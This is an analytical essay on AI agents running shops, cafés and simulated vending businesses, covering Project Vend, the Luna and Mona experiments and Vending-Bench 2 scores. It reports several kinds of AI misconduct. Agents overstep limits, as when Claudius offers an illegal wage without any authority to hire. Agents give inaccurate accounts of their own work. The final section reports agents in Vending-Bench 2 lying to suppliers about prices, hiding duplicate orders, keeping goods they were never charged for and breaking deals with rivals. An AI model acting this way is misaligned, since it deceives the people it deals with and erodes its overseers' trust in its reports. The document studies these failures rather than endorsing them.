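Other simulations have shown similar weaknesses. In *AutoVend*, where one agent manages 20 vending machines for 180 days, all 15 runs ended with more money than they started with. None of the nine models in the first Vending-Bench achieved that in all its runs. But four of the five *AutoVend* models earned less than a program that followed standard rules for managing stock, and in 13 runs assets grew more slowly late in the run than early on. Changing conditions in the simulation may explain some of that slowdown. One agent, running on GLM-5.3-Flash, tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines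 when only three units remained. It corrected itself, but made the same four requests again five days later.

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) looked for learning in a more demanding setting, where agents ran up to four online stores for a year and bargained with suppliers. A buyer who remembers the last price can use it to ask for a lower one. But in 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier, 16 of the 18 models showed no clear sign of getting prices down over the year. The agents could keep up to 20 notes that the software never deleted, and they knew in advance when it would remove older text from view. Four of the models went bankrupt in some of their runs. *RetailBench* (2026), a supermarket simulation, likewise found that the models that survived to the end lacked a consistent long-term policy and earned far less than an ideal policy would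 have.

Lost coherence probably doesn't explain the whole gap between agents and people in MerchantBench. GPT-5.6 Sol with ReAct acted in at least 99.4% of its windows in every 30-day stretch and used its tools nearly as often as the humans did, yet it finished with 40,890 yuan, less than a fifth of the human average. It kept 51.3% of its sales revenue as profit, compared with the humans' 35.3%, but it handled only 996 orders to their 9,442. GPT-4o mini had sold too much too cheaply, while this far more capable model seems to have charged too much and sold too little. The humans also kept changing their products to suit the season and moved into more expensive goods as their cash grew, so prices were probably not the only reason for the gap.

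## What reduced the losses: procedures, tools and a manager agent

After the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs gave Claudius newer models, better information, fixed procedures and a manager. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that the shop had mostly stopped losing money. Knowing which change reduced the losses would help explain what had gone wrong before. Sales targets and a supervisor should help a shopkeeper who is lazy or cares more about his customers than about the owner, but one who loses money because he doesn't know what things cost needs a price list and a checklist.

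Which remedy works is only a rough clue to whether a shopkeeper was incompetent or disloyal, because each remedy can also help with the other problem. A sales target tells an honest shopkeeper what the owner wants, which helps if he had misunderstood the job. A compulsory price check makes it harder for a disloyal one to undercharge his friends and plead ignorance. Hendry had the same difficulty, finding that honest and self-seeking agents lead to nearly the same predictions. Remedies that only supply facts are the most informative. Showing a shopkeeper what he paid for a can of drink doesn't make him more loyal, so if he then stops selling it below cost, he probably hadn't known the cost.

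### New models, tools and checks

In the second phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5 instead of Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic added no new defences against customers who tried to manipulate Claudius.

Many of the new tools gave Claudius facts that it used to have to remember or guess. Its inventory system now always displayed what it had paid for each item. It also got customer relationship management software, which tracks customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders. With these records it could at least look for evidence when a customer claimed that Claudius had already agreed to something. A web browser let it compare prices and delivery times on suppliers' own sites. Claudius still could not pay for goods by itself, because Anthropic wanted a person to see every purchase first.

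Claudius could also create payment links and collect a customer's money before ordering anything. This protects the shop from a customer who asks for something odd and then changes his mind. It should also prevent a repeat of the invented Venmo account, since Claudius doesn't have to supply an account name. Two smaller tools let Claudius set reminders and collect feedback through online forms.

Anthropic rated as among the most effective changes a procedure that required Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Its prices tended to go up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both were more realistic. Anthropic concluded that "bureaucracy matters", and described procedures and checklists as a kind of institutional memory that helps employees avoid common mistakes.

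A language model needs this kind of memory more than most employees do. A person who loses $20 on a metal cube will probably look up the cost next time without being told. Claudius announced that it would end its discount codes but was offering them again within days. A lesson from one conversation did not reliably carry over to the next, whereas an instruction in the prompt is there every time the agent runs.

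Andon Labs also changed how Claudius handled its messages. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview from 2026, the founders recalled that a single agent might have ten Slack conversations open at once and had to jump between orders and research. They split it into parallel branches, each with its own conversation history and some shared memory. Customers still felt they were talking to one shopkeeper. If overload had caused some of the bad decisions, this change should have reduced them without making the agent more loyal or better informed about costs.

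People had to choose all these remedies. The founders said that models were still very bad at knowing which tools they needed. When they let models build their own tools for a business much like the vending machine, the models tended to produce elaborate inventory systems with unnecessary features and did not improve them over time. So the second phase's better results came partly from the work of Anthropic and Andon Labs, who had studied the losses and decided what would prevent them. An owner who had the same model but lacked that experience might still get the first phase's results.

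### A separate agent for merchandise

Clothius, the merchandise agent, took over requests for custom T-shirts, hats, socks and similar goods. It had tools for placing an image on an object and ordering the result. Its most popular products were stress balls with Anthropic's name on them. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, the stress balls had a profit margin of over 40%, while hats with the shop's brand, Vendings and Stuff, sold at a loss of 50%.

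If these margins are shares of the selling price, a stress ball that cost $3 sold for more than $5, and a hat that cost $15 sold for $10. Anthropic wasn't entirely sure why the hats were so cheap. They suggest that an agent can sell below cost even after its owner has improved its access to cost information, but Anthropic describes the new cost display only as a tool for Claudius, so Clothius may not have had it.

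Anthropic considered Clothius a more successful addition than the manager, and thought this was partly because the clear separation of roles let Claudius concentrate on food and drink. That is plausible, but custom merchandise may also just be an easier business. Employees can compare the price of a Coke with the free one in the next fridge, but they have no such comparison for an Anthropic stress ball and are unlikely to find another seller. A single agent with the same design tools might have made much the same profit on merchandise.

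### Seymour Cash

Anthropic and Andon Labs added Seymour Cash, the AI chief executive, to put pressure on Claudius. Petersson told Latent Space that Claudius had not been prioritizing the shop's finances. Seymour Cash was therefore prompted, in the strongest terms, to put profit first.

Seymour Cash, the chief executive, had a tool for setting Claudius objectives, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel the two agents shared. In one message, Seymour Cash praised Claudius for taking $408.75 in a day, which was 208% of its target. It also announced a target of $15,000 for the quarter, of which the shop had so far earned $2,649.20. All financial decisions now needed Seymour Cash's approval, and Claudius was not to price anything at a margin below 50%.

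The message gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, but the difference between the two figures it gave is $12,350.80. The chief executive may have copied one of those two figures from an earlier report. The error did no harm, but it is a concern because this agent checks the shopkeeper's numbers.

Seymour Cash seemed to reduce the losses it was meant to reduce, but other concessions increased. After it arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of giveaways by half, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It refused more than 100 requests from Claudius to treat a customer leniently, but it approved about eight times as many, or more than 800.

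An 89% approval rate could be consistent with good management, because staff may learn not to bring a good manager bad ideas, and Anthropic didn't report how many of the approved requests were reasonable. The growth in refunds and credits is more worrying, because it suggests that they replaced some of the discounts. A full refund gives up the whole price, four times as much as a 25% discount.

Anthropic reported these changes as counts of discounts, refunds and other concessions, not their dollar value. Whether the owner came out ahead depends on that value. The example below uses invented starting amounts and assumes that the average size of each type of concession stayed the same.

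| Concession | Reported change | Invented cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts | Down about 80% | $100 | $20 |
| Giveaways | Down by half | $40 | $20 |
| Refunds | Tripled | $30 | $90 |
| Store credits | Doubled | $20 | $40 |
| Total | | $190 | $170 |

In this example, the shop saves $20. If refunds had cost $50 instead of $30 before the manager arrived, the total would have risen from $210 to $230. In general, the shop saves money only if 80% of the old discounts plus half of the old giveaways exceeds the old credits plus twice the old refunds.

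Some of the refunds were probably justified. A shop owes customers their money back if the goods never arrive, and a shop that sells more will have more late parcels. Store credit costs the shop nothing until a customer uses it, and then only the wholesale price of the goods. But Anthropic regarded both refunds and credits as entirely lost revenue, and wrote that the business may have started to make money in spite of its chief executive.

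The founders of Andon Labs told Latent Space how the supervision broke down. Seymour Cash began as a tough manager who watched the margins. Claudius would then say that a customer was in a difficult situation and should get a discount, and Seymour Cash would agree to make an exception. After enough of these exchanges, the two agents held the same view on whatever they discussed. Petersson guessed that both were still helpful assistants underneath, and that they drifted back to that trained behavior when hours of talking to each other filled the context window with their own messages. Their overnight conversations about transcendence may have had the same cause.

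Anthropic pointed out that Claudius and its manager, Seymour Cash, were the same underlying model and therefore shared many blind spots, which limited how many mistakes a second review could catch. Suppose Claudius wrongly grants one bad request in five, and a supervisor reviews each one it grants. If the supervisor errs just as often but independently of Claudius, only one bad request in 25 gets past both. If it makes exactly the same mistakes, one in five still gets through, and the owner has paid for the extra computing. The actual result was presumably between these two cases, since Seymour Cash did refuse some requests. Seymour Cash also heard about most customers through Claudius, which was already inclined to grant their requests.

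The failure of supervision does not rule out disloyalty as the problem. If Claudius lost money because it put customers ahead of the owner, a supervisor with the same inclination could hardly have corrected it. A proper test would need a manager who reliably takes the owner's side, such as a person or a model with different training. The evidence against laziness is somewhat better. Claudius already answered every request and sometimes worked through the night, so sales targets could bring out little extra effort.

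By 2026, Claudius and Seymour Cash were running on a newer Sonnet model and had divided the work quite sensibly. Seymour Cash handled new projects, such as a mystery box it wanted to sell, while Claudius handled everyday requests. Claudius also quoted fewer prices that were too low, so it had less need for strict management. The two still sometimes failed to coordinate. Seymour Cash once told Claudius to leave a purchase to it, but Claudius had already started the checkout and reported the purchase just after being told to stop. Seymour Cash complained that this was the third time Claudius had ignored its instructions, and said they would have to talk about Claudius's job.

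### How far the improvement points to a cause

By the later part of the second phase, weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared. The Decoder described Anthropic's chart as showing heavy losses in April and May 2025 and consistent weekly profits from October. The results combined all the shop's locations. During the same period, the shop added a second machine in San Francisco and opened in New York and London, so part of the growth in profit may reflect a larger business. But more sales alone would not turn a loss into a profit, because a shop that sells every item below cost loses more as it grows.

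The timing gives little indication of which remedy reduced the losses. Anthropic acknowledged that there was no clean break between the two phases and that it kept changing the set-up throughout. Seymour Cash's message about its quarterly target refers to the third quarter, so the manager was probably at work before October, when the steady profits began. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, which makes the newer model an obvious candidate for the last part of the improvement. However, Anthropic did not say when it switched the shop to Sonnet 4.5 or which instructions it rewrote in the same weeks.

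Anthropic also noted that its employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals and had largely moved on to other tricks. That alone could greatly reduce discounts. Suppose Claudius consistently granted half the discounts employees requested. If requests fell from 100 a month to 20, the number granted would fall from 50 to 10, an 80% reduction without any change in Claudius's judgment. Anthropic didn't report how many people asked, so the effect of boredom can't be separated from that of the manager or of the better prompts, which Anthropic also credits with curbing unwise discounts.

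Most of the first month's loss came from one bad day of trading in metal cubes. The shop's later results might have looked better even without any changes, once it had sold the cubes and customers had tired of the joke.

Anthropic would have needed a control shop to measure the effect of each remedy separately. It had machines in three cities, so in principle it could have given one the price checks without the manager, given another the manager without the price checks, and left the third unchanged. Each would have had to run for months, because one large purchase can outweigh weeks of ordinary sales. The newsroom test used both versions of the shop, but one after the other and with customers who were determined to break them. The version with a manager also gave its stock away.

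The change in Claudius's quotes is better evidence for the price checks than the profit figures are. When Anthropic required Claudius to research the price and delivery time of a new product, it quoted higher prices and longer waits. A new manager or a bored customer might also lead to higher prices, but neither would be likely to lengthen delivery estimates. This supports the view that many of the first phase's bad quotes came from guessing. The result also resembles what Kauppi and van Raaij found among government buyers, whose unauthorised purchases fell with training and guidance but not with monitoring of outputs.

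But the check also reminded Claudius, each time it looked up a cost before naming a price, that the price was supposed to cover the cost. Andon Labs had already found that reminders of the profit goal kept agents on track. The reminder might therefore have helped an agent that knew its costs but gave too much weight to the customer. The visible purchase costs would be a cleaner test of whether the information itself helped, since they came without an instruction, but Anthropic did not report their effect separately.

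The profits may also flatter the agents, because, as Anthropic acknowledged, people still had to rescue them from awkward situations with customers.

### Onions and a security guard

The procedures dealt with mistakes Claudius had already made, but the onion contract was a new kind of request. Although Seymour Cash researched onion prices, neither agent asked why a snack shop should make the deal.

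The engineer was going to buy the 400 pounds of onions directly in January, so the shop would never handle them. The two sides would only settle the difference between the January price and the agreed $0.65 a pound. The shop would lose $60 if onions cost $0.80 a pound and gain $60 if they cost $0.50. It would be betting on the price of onions without charging a fee for the risk. If both outcomes were equally likely, it would make nothing on average, and it would do worse if the engineer knew more about onions than the agents did. The chief executive called the idea brilliant, even though it had demanded a 50% margin on every sale.

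The agents dropped the plan when another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act of 1958. Whether the law covered the plan is less clear than Anthropic's account implies. The ban, in the U.S. Code's *7 U.S.C. § 13-1* (2024), applies to contracts for future delivery made "on or subject to the rules of any board of trade", which roughly means an organised exchange. A private deal in an office Slack channel doesn't obviously fit, though other rules on financial contracts might apply. Breaking the onion ban is a misdemeanour with a fine of up to $5,000, far more than the shop stood to lose on the bet, so cancelling was sensible even if the employee had overstated the law. But the agents had not checked for legal problems beforehand, and they dropped the plan as readily as they had adopted it, relying on whoever had spoken last.

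Claudius also had trouble with shoplifting. When a member of Anthropic's education team reported seeing several people take things from the fridge without paying, Claudius asked what they had taken so that it could message them and demand payment, but it had no way to find out who they were. It then offered the employee $10 an hour to become its security officer.

The offer was illegally low. The state minimum wage was $16.50 in 2025, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *California's minimum wage set to increase to $16.90 per hour* (2025). The San Francisco Office of Labor Standards Enforcement's *Historical San Francisco Minimum Wage Rates* lists a higher city minimum of $18.67 through June 2025 and $19.18 from July.

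A guard would have been a poor investment at any of these wages. At $19.18 an hour, an eight-hour shift would have cost $153.44. On the day Seymour Cash congratulated Claudius for taking in $408.75, a 40% margin on everything would have yielded $163.50, nearly all of which would have gone to the guard. Even at the illegal $10 an hour, a guard would have had to prevent the theft of $80 worth of goods every day to cover his wages. Claudius had asked which items were missing, but apparently not how much they were worth.

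Another employee pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone and that the wage was too low. Claudius backed down and said the job would have needed the chief executive's approval anyway. That approval was a weak safeguard, because Seymour Cash, the chief executive, had been ready to go ahead with the onion contract.

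## The San Francisco store and the Stockholm café

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, both run by agents that could hire people. Claudius had no authority to hire a security guard. Andon Labs said in its launch announcement, quoted in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*, that vending machines had become too easy for the best models. The new jobs were harder mainly because they involved staff, premises and suppliers with deadlines. Both businesses also owed rent and wages however well the agents managed them, so a falling bank balance is weaker evidence against the agent here than it was in the offices.

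### Luna's store

Andon Market opened on 10 April on Union Street, in San Francisco's upscale Cow Hollow district. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish article that draws on New York Times reporting, reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and put $100,000 into an account. The company then gave an agent called Luna a debit card and told it to run the store and make a profit. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

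To open the store, Luna found contractors and painters on Yelp, gave them instructions by telephone, paid them and left a review, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. It also advertised the jobs, interviewed the candidates, wrote a staff handbook, chose the stock and set the prices. It didn't always tell candidates that it was an AI. When one of them said he couldn't see its face because the camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face.

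Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, claims that Luna made dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and took problems such as broken tools to "the Board". Agents often misreport their own work, so the post is weak evidence of how independent Luna was.

People did more of the work than the post implies. Andon Labs obtained the permits, employed the staff and handled personnel matters, so if Luna cancelled a shift, people sorted out the pay. Two clerks, paid $22 to $24 an hour, opened the store, stacked the shelves and watched for thieves. One of them, Felix Carson, told IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist. In the same interview, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), he admitted that he sometimes ignored Luna's requests to check something in the back because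 he didn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. He still thought Luna was a decent manager and praised its flexibility when employees needed time off.

### Luna's mistakes

Luna made at least one serious mistake with the staff schedule, but reports differ. *An AI built a boutique with $100,000, then panicked* describes a panic when no one showed up to work, and places some of the store's errors on its opening weekend. Particle.news' *AI Bot Luna Runs a San Francisco Store in Live Retail Experiment* mentions one day with no worker scheduled. According to bzh.life, Luna assigned too few people to the weekend peak and changed this after talking to the team, while Spider's Web reports that scheduling errors closed the store for several days. The reports may describe separate mistakes, or some may exaggerate the same one. On any day the store was closed, it lost that day's sales and still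 owed about $250 in rent.

Luna also bought too many candles, which made the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). An employee said it kept ordering them in every size, scent and shape. Candles keep for years, so the owner loses money on them only if the store has to mark them down or never sells them. In the meantime, they take up shelf space and cash that could have gone into more popular stock. Luna also ordered 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet, then put them on sale in the store. Some of the clothing and mugs it ordered had a misprinted logo, a smiley face reduced to a circle.

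Other errors cost very little. When Luna checked photographs of the floor, it repeatedly mistook a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked Carson to remove it. A new employee might make this mistake only once. Each request cost the store about $2 if it wasted five minutes of a clerk's time.

Buying something from Luna was also difficult. Spider's Web found no price tags in the store, so customers had to phone Luna to ask. A mug cost $28, a handful of pistachios $14 and a bar of soap $10. When a reporter from the local news site SFGate wanted an Olipop, a brand of soda, the clerk wasn't allowed to sell it to him, and Luna told him that the store didn't sell lollipops. Some customers will leave rather than phone an AI to ask a price. But if Andon Labs chose this arrangement so that people would talk to Luna, the lost sales result from the experiment's design rather than the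 agent's judgment.

In August, Luna dismissed a clerk who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan reported that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote and had to be reminded of it before the dismissal. According to SFGate, the clerk had also left their post during shifts and charged snacks to the store's card. Jensen and Meckling had this sort of self-interested conduct in mind, but here a human employee was responsible for it. As the supervisor, Luna should have noticed, but it failed to because it could not remember its own rules.

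### Separating the running costs from the errors

The store had lost about $13,000 by late April, according to bzh.life. In KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna said the store could turn a profit in three months, which the founders thought unlikely. In September, SFGate's reporter found monitors in the store that displayed its sales to the exact dollar. About $60,000 of the $100,000 remained, and revenue was far below the token cost, the amount the owner pays to run the model. The store was still open, but nobody else was inside when he arrived on a weekday afternoon. When IEEE Spectrum interviewed Carson an hour into a shift, two customers had come in, and both had left with free pins and stickers without buying anything.

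The missing $40,000 should not be attributed to Luna's mistakes. The estimates below cover the roughly 22 weeks from the opening to SFGate's report and assume that both clerks worked 40 hours a week.

| Cost | Estimated amount | Would a competent manager have had it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | $37,500 | Yes |
| Wages | $38,720 to $42,240 | Mostly |
| Fitting out and opening stock | Unknown | Mostly, though with fewer candles |
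| Running the model | More than the store's revenue | No, but a human manager would have drawn a salary |
| Misprints and unwanted supplies | Unknown, probably small | No |
| Days closed by mistake | The profit on those days' sales | No |

Rent and wages alone come to at least $76,000, nearly twice the fall in the balance. Sales can't have made up the difference if they didn't cover the cost of the model. Andon Labs was presumably paying some of these bills from another account, so the $60,000 overstates how well the store was doing.

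Luna estimated that the store needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. Rent is about $250 a day, and 80 hours of wages a week at $22 an hour is about $251 a day, which together come to almost exactly that amount. The estimate is right for these two costs if it refers to profit on the goods, but if it refers to sales, it leaves out what the goods cost. If half the price of each item is profit, the store would have to sell $1,000 worth of goods a day, or about 36 of its $28 mugs. A human manager with the same building and clerks would have had the same target.

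Suppose the store lost $80,000 in its first five months, counting every bill, and a competent manager would have lost $50,000 while building a customer base. The agency loss is then $30,000. The errors that journalists listed can hardly account for that much. Most of it would have to come from missed sales, and the most likely reason for those is the stock, which the SFGate reporter compared to a hodgepodge of white elephant gifts. Choosing things that few people want is a failure of judgment, but no single order stands out as the mistake. The $50,000 is also a guess, since nobody ran a second store on Union Street with a human in charge.

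The store may have benefited its owner in ways that don't appear in the accounts. Barmann (2026) wrote in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that the store had no clear purpose beyond marketing the company behind it. In September, Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, a platform where other people can hand their businesses over to agents. If the store brings in customers for Pion, Andon Labs could reasonably regard part of its loss as advertising.

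### Mona's café

The Stockholm café opened on 18 April with a much smaller budget. Andon Labs told its agent, Mona, to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, work out the details itself and ask for new tools if it needed them. *Human Barista, AI Boss*, an Associated Press report carried by Republic World, describes how Mona arranged electricity and internet, got permits for food handling and outdoor seating, opened accounts with wholesalers and advertised for staff.

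Mona's hiring was sensible. About 30 people applied, some with PhDs, but Mona looked for someone who could make coffee and interviewed Kajetan Grzelczak, who had done so for four years, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). Mona could also negotiate. Dr. Web's *Sechstausend Servietten und kein Toaster* (2026) reports that it charged 9,000 kronor for 300 free-coffee codes that the buyer could give away. The café received 30 kronor (about $2.80) per cup in advance and kept the money even if a code went unused. A start-up paid another 3,000 kronor to have a pastry named after it for three months.

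Mona was much worse at buying supplies. Besides the 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes because the fresh ones for the sandwiches kept spoiling. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs as saying that the baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". Futurism also reports that Mona ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves, and missed bread orders.

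Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs said Mona placed repeat orders because earlier ones had dropped out of its context window. This explains the napkins well but not the tomatoes, because Mona was buying those for fresh sandwiches and still chose canned ones, which are unsuitable.

The napkins were less wasteful than they sound. Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026) reported 50 to 80 customers a day early on. At one napkin each, 80 customers a day would use 6,000 napkins in 75 days. Missed deadlines probably did more damage. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, Mona missed its main wholesaler's ordering deadline five times and had to place expensive emergency orders with a grocery delivery service. A barista had to come in on his day off to receive one delivery at 5 a.m. Mona also placed ten orders with one supplier of disposable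 goods within 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees.

That $106 is one of the few losses at either business with a definite cause and amount, and it is tiny compared with the café's spending. By early May, the café had taken in more than $5,700 but had less than $5,000 left of a budget of just over $21,000. If the takings went into the same account, the café had spent around $22,000. Much of this went on one-time setup costs that any new café has to pay.

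The café's balance had fallen further by June, when Nextgov/FCW's reporter visited and saw a screen on the wall showing a drop from 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) to 18,486 (about $1,700) since 15 March. The starting sum is higher than the one in the Associated Press report, so Andon Labs may have added money, or the two figures may cover different things. The café lost another 715 kronor on the morning of the visit, so running costs were clearly part of the problem by then.

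### A change of model and an empty display

By June, Andon Labs had also replaced Google's Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Grzelczak believed this was a test of how differently the new model would run the café. He found Mona more controlling than before. It counted supplies down to the box and asked why a table hadn't ordered cinnamon buns and whether staff had tried to sell them. But on the day of the visit the café had no buns because Mona had not ordered any, and most of the menu was unavailable. Mona had also booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff, and arranged an early Sunday delivery although the driver had no key or door code.

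The café had much the same trouble under models from two companies, so the cause is unlikely to be peculiar to Gemini. The scaffolding could still be the cause, because the two models probably shared many tools and records.

In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. The café was still open, and a Vietnamese report, Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI* (2026), mentions that Andon Labs had moved Mona to a newer OpenAI model. Two months earlier, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol had turned $500 into an average of $14,428 in a simulated year of running a vending machine, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

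Kenh14 reports that Mona stopped ordering pastries and fresh food during the summer because staff were throwing away unsold pastries. This decision probably hurt the café most. The only food left was a sealed chocolate ball that kept at room temperature. Rubel Ali, one of the two baristas, said that office workers and families came in at lunchtime, asked for food and walked out, some of them saying they would never return.

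Mona had eliminated the waste, but a good café throws some food away. If a bun costs 15 kronor and sells for 45, Mona should keep adding buns to the order until the last one has only a one-in-three chance of selling, because that bun brings in 15 kronor on average, just enough to cover its cost. It would be thrown away on about two days out of three. Mona should order even more if customers also buy coffee with a bun, or stop coming when there is no food.

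Mona's surplus orders in the spring left goods on a shelf that people could count and laugh at, but the missing pastries left no such evidence. The decision doesn't explain the whole decline, since many of the first visitors came out of curiosity and some would not have come back under a human manager either.

### How the errors compare with those in the offices

| Kind of error | Office shops, 2025 | Store and café, 2026 |
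|---|---|---|
| Giving in to customers | Discount codes, free stock, a PlayStation 5 | No reported mass giveaway |
| Forgetting | Discounts that returned days after Claudius ended them | Repeat orders of napkins, a forgotten staff policy |
| Misjudging stock | Metal cubes, Coke Zero beside a free fridge | Candles, canned tomatoes, no pastries |
| Misjudging the premises | An offer to deliver goods in person | The electrical cover, a delivery to a locked café |
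| Managing staff | An illegally low wage offer | Unfilled shifts, an event nobody had told the staff about |

The first row shows the largest change. At Anthropic and the Wall Street Journal, the customers knew they were testing a machine, could write to it for weeks and had colleagues to amuse. A shopper on Union Street has little reason to forge a board resolution, and has to talk to Luna by telephone with a clerk nearby. If Luna set the wrong prices, the $28 mug and the $14 handful of pistachios suggest they were too high.

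Luna and Mona also ran on newer models than Claudius did in its first month, and Andon Labs had spent a year learning how these shops go wrong. Either could account for some of the improvement, so we can't credit all of it to better-behaved customers. We also don't know how Luna would respond to 140 messages from an investigative reporter.

Mona did make some concessions, accepting promotional offers and running one event at a loss for the exposure, according to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Andon Labs News & Updates*. A human café owner might well do the same in the first month, when attracting people matters more than the profit on each cup. But this pays off only if the visitors come back, and by November the café had hardly any food to offer them.

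## Higher profits and deception in the 2026 simulations

While Mona was failing to keep a café supplied with buns, newer models were running simulated vending machines at a healthy profit. Andon Labs released a harder simulation, Vending-Bench 2, in November 2025, and the best average balance after a simulated year nearly tripled over the next ten months. Many of these agents also lied to suppliers, held back refunds and fixed prices with their rivals, making money for the owner at other people's expense, whereas Claudius had lost its owner money by being too generous to customers.

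### A harder simulated year

As in the first Vending-Bench, each agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. Each run now lasts a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to Andon Labs.

Late deliveries alone had derailed many of the earlier agents. The new version adds problems that Andon Labs had encountered while running real machines. Some suppliers quote absurd prices, or offer one deal and then substitute a worse one. Honest suppliers bargain hard, and any supplier can deliver late or go out of business. Unhappy customers can demand a refund at any time. The agents also get better tools for taking notes and setting reminders.

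Unsold stock no longer counts towards the score. The system prompt tells the agent that it works for a company called Vendings and Stuff and will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". V2 Radio's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes a blunter instruction from that model's test, to "do whatever it takes" to maximise the balance, and neither sentence mentions honesty or the law.

In a second version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods and send money, but each has its own score. According to Inc. Russia, the agents in the July 2026 games knew that their rivals were AIs but not which models, because they all used human aliases. They could also report each other to management, which accepted complaints but never acted on them.

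### What the models earned

| Date | Model | Average balance, alone | Average balance, Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 | – |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 | $3,591 | – |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | – |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | – |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | About $7,000 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | About $7,400 |
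| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | – | About $3,200 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| September 2026 | Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

A solo score is normally the average of five runs, but Andon Labs ran the last three models six times each. The July Arena balances come from TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. The September balances are averages of four games. Most of the other models in the table also played in the Arena.

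Some press reports confuse the two versions. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* says that Opus 5 won with a record profit of $11,182 by repeatedly lying and breaking deals. But that figure is its average balance in the solo version, including the $500 it started with, and a solo agent has no rivals to make deals with. Opus 5 broke the deals in the Arena, where it came second. Its solo record beat Opus 4.7 by only $245, and Andon Labs' leaderboard gives its score a margin of plus or minus $2,094, so the difference could easily be chance.

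According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in a year. GPT-6 Astra, the best of these agents, made about a quarter of that. If the estimate is right, Astra's agency loss was about $47,500, nearly all of it forgone profit.

The scores also leave out the cost of running the model, which at the Stockholm café often equaled or exceeded the day's sales. A simulated year cost $810 in fees with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. These fees reduce Astra's lead from $1,087 to $381, and an owner might reasonably prefer the cheaper model. However, GPT-6 Sol lied to its suppliers, and Andon Labs reported that Astra never did.

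### Invented quotes and unpaid refunds

Most of the lies to suppliers were about prices. Claude World reports that Opus 4.6 got a 40% price cut from one supplier by claiming to be a loyal customer who ordered more than 500 units a month from them and nobody else. But it had bought from their competitors, and it placed only one more order with this supplier. Opus 4.6 also cited rival quotes for crisps, though no such quotes appeared in the simulation.

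Opus 5.5 did this more methodically. On day 200 of one run, it worked out the prices it wanted from a new supplier, about 79% of what it had been paying. It then told the supplier that its previous distributor had charged those prices. It listed a can of Coke at $0.95, for example, when it had paid about $1.20. Opus also wrote that it had dealt with the old distributor for months, when it had been about three weeks.

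In another run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda and asked its supplier to lower the price to $1.00, but the supplier refused. Thirteen steps later, it told a competing supplier that it currently paid $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price. The lie would save the owner 35 cents a can, or $350 on a thousand cans.

A wrong price in an email could be an honest mistake, since the models often misremember prices. Andon Labs therefore counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This is a much better test than anyone could apply to the Venmo account that Claudius invented, although a model can still overlook a figure in its context window. The errors on the day-200 list are hard to explain by carelessness, because they all favoured the owner by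 nearly the same proportion.

When suppliers sent Grok 4.7 the same order twice, it hid the duplicate from them and recorded this in its notes as a policy. Better notes can help a forgetful agent like Claudius, but they preserve dishonest practices just as well as sensible ones. GPT-6 Sol likewise kept goods it was never charged for, and sold stock it had promised to withdraw.

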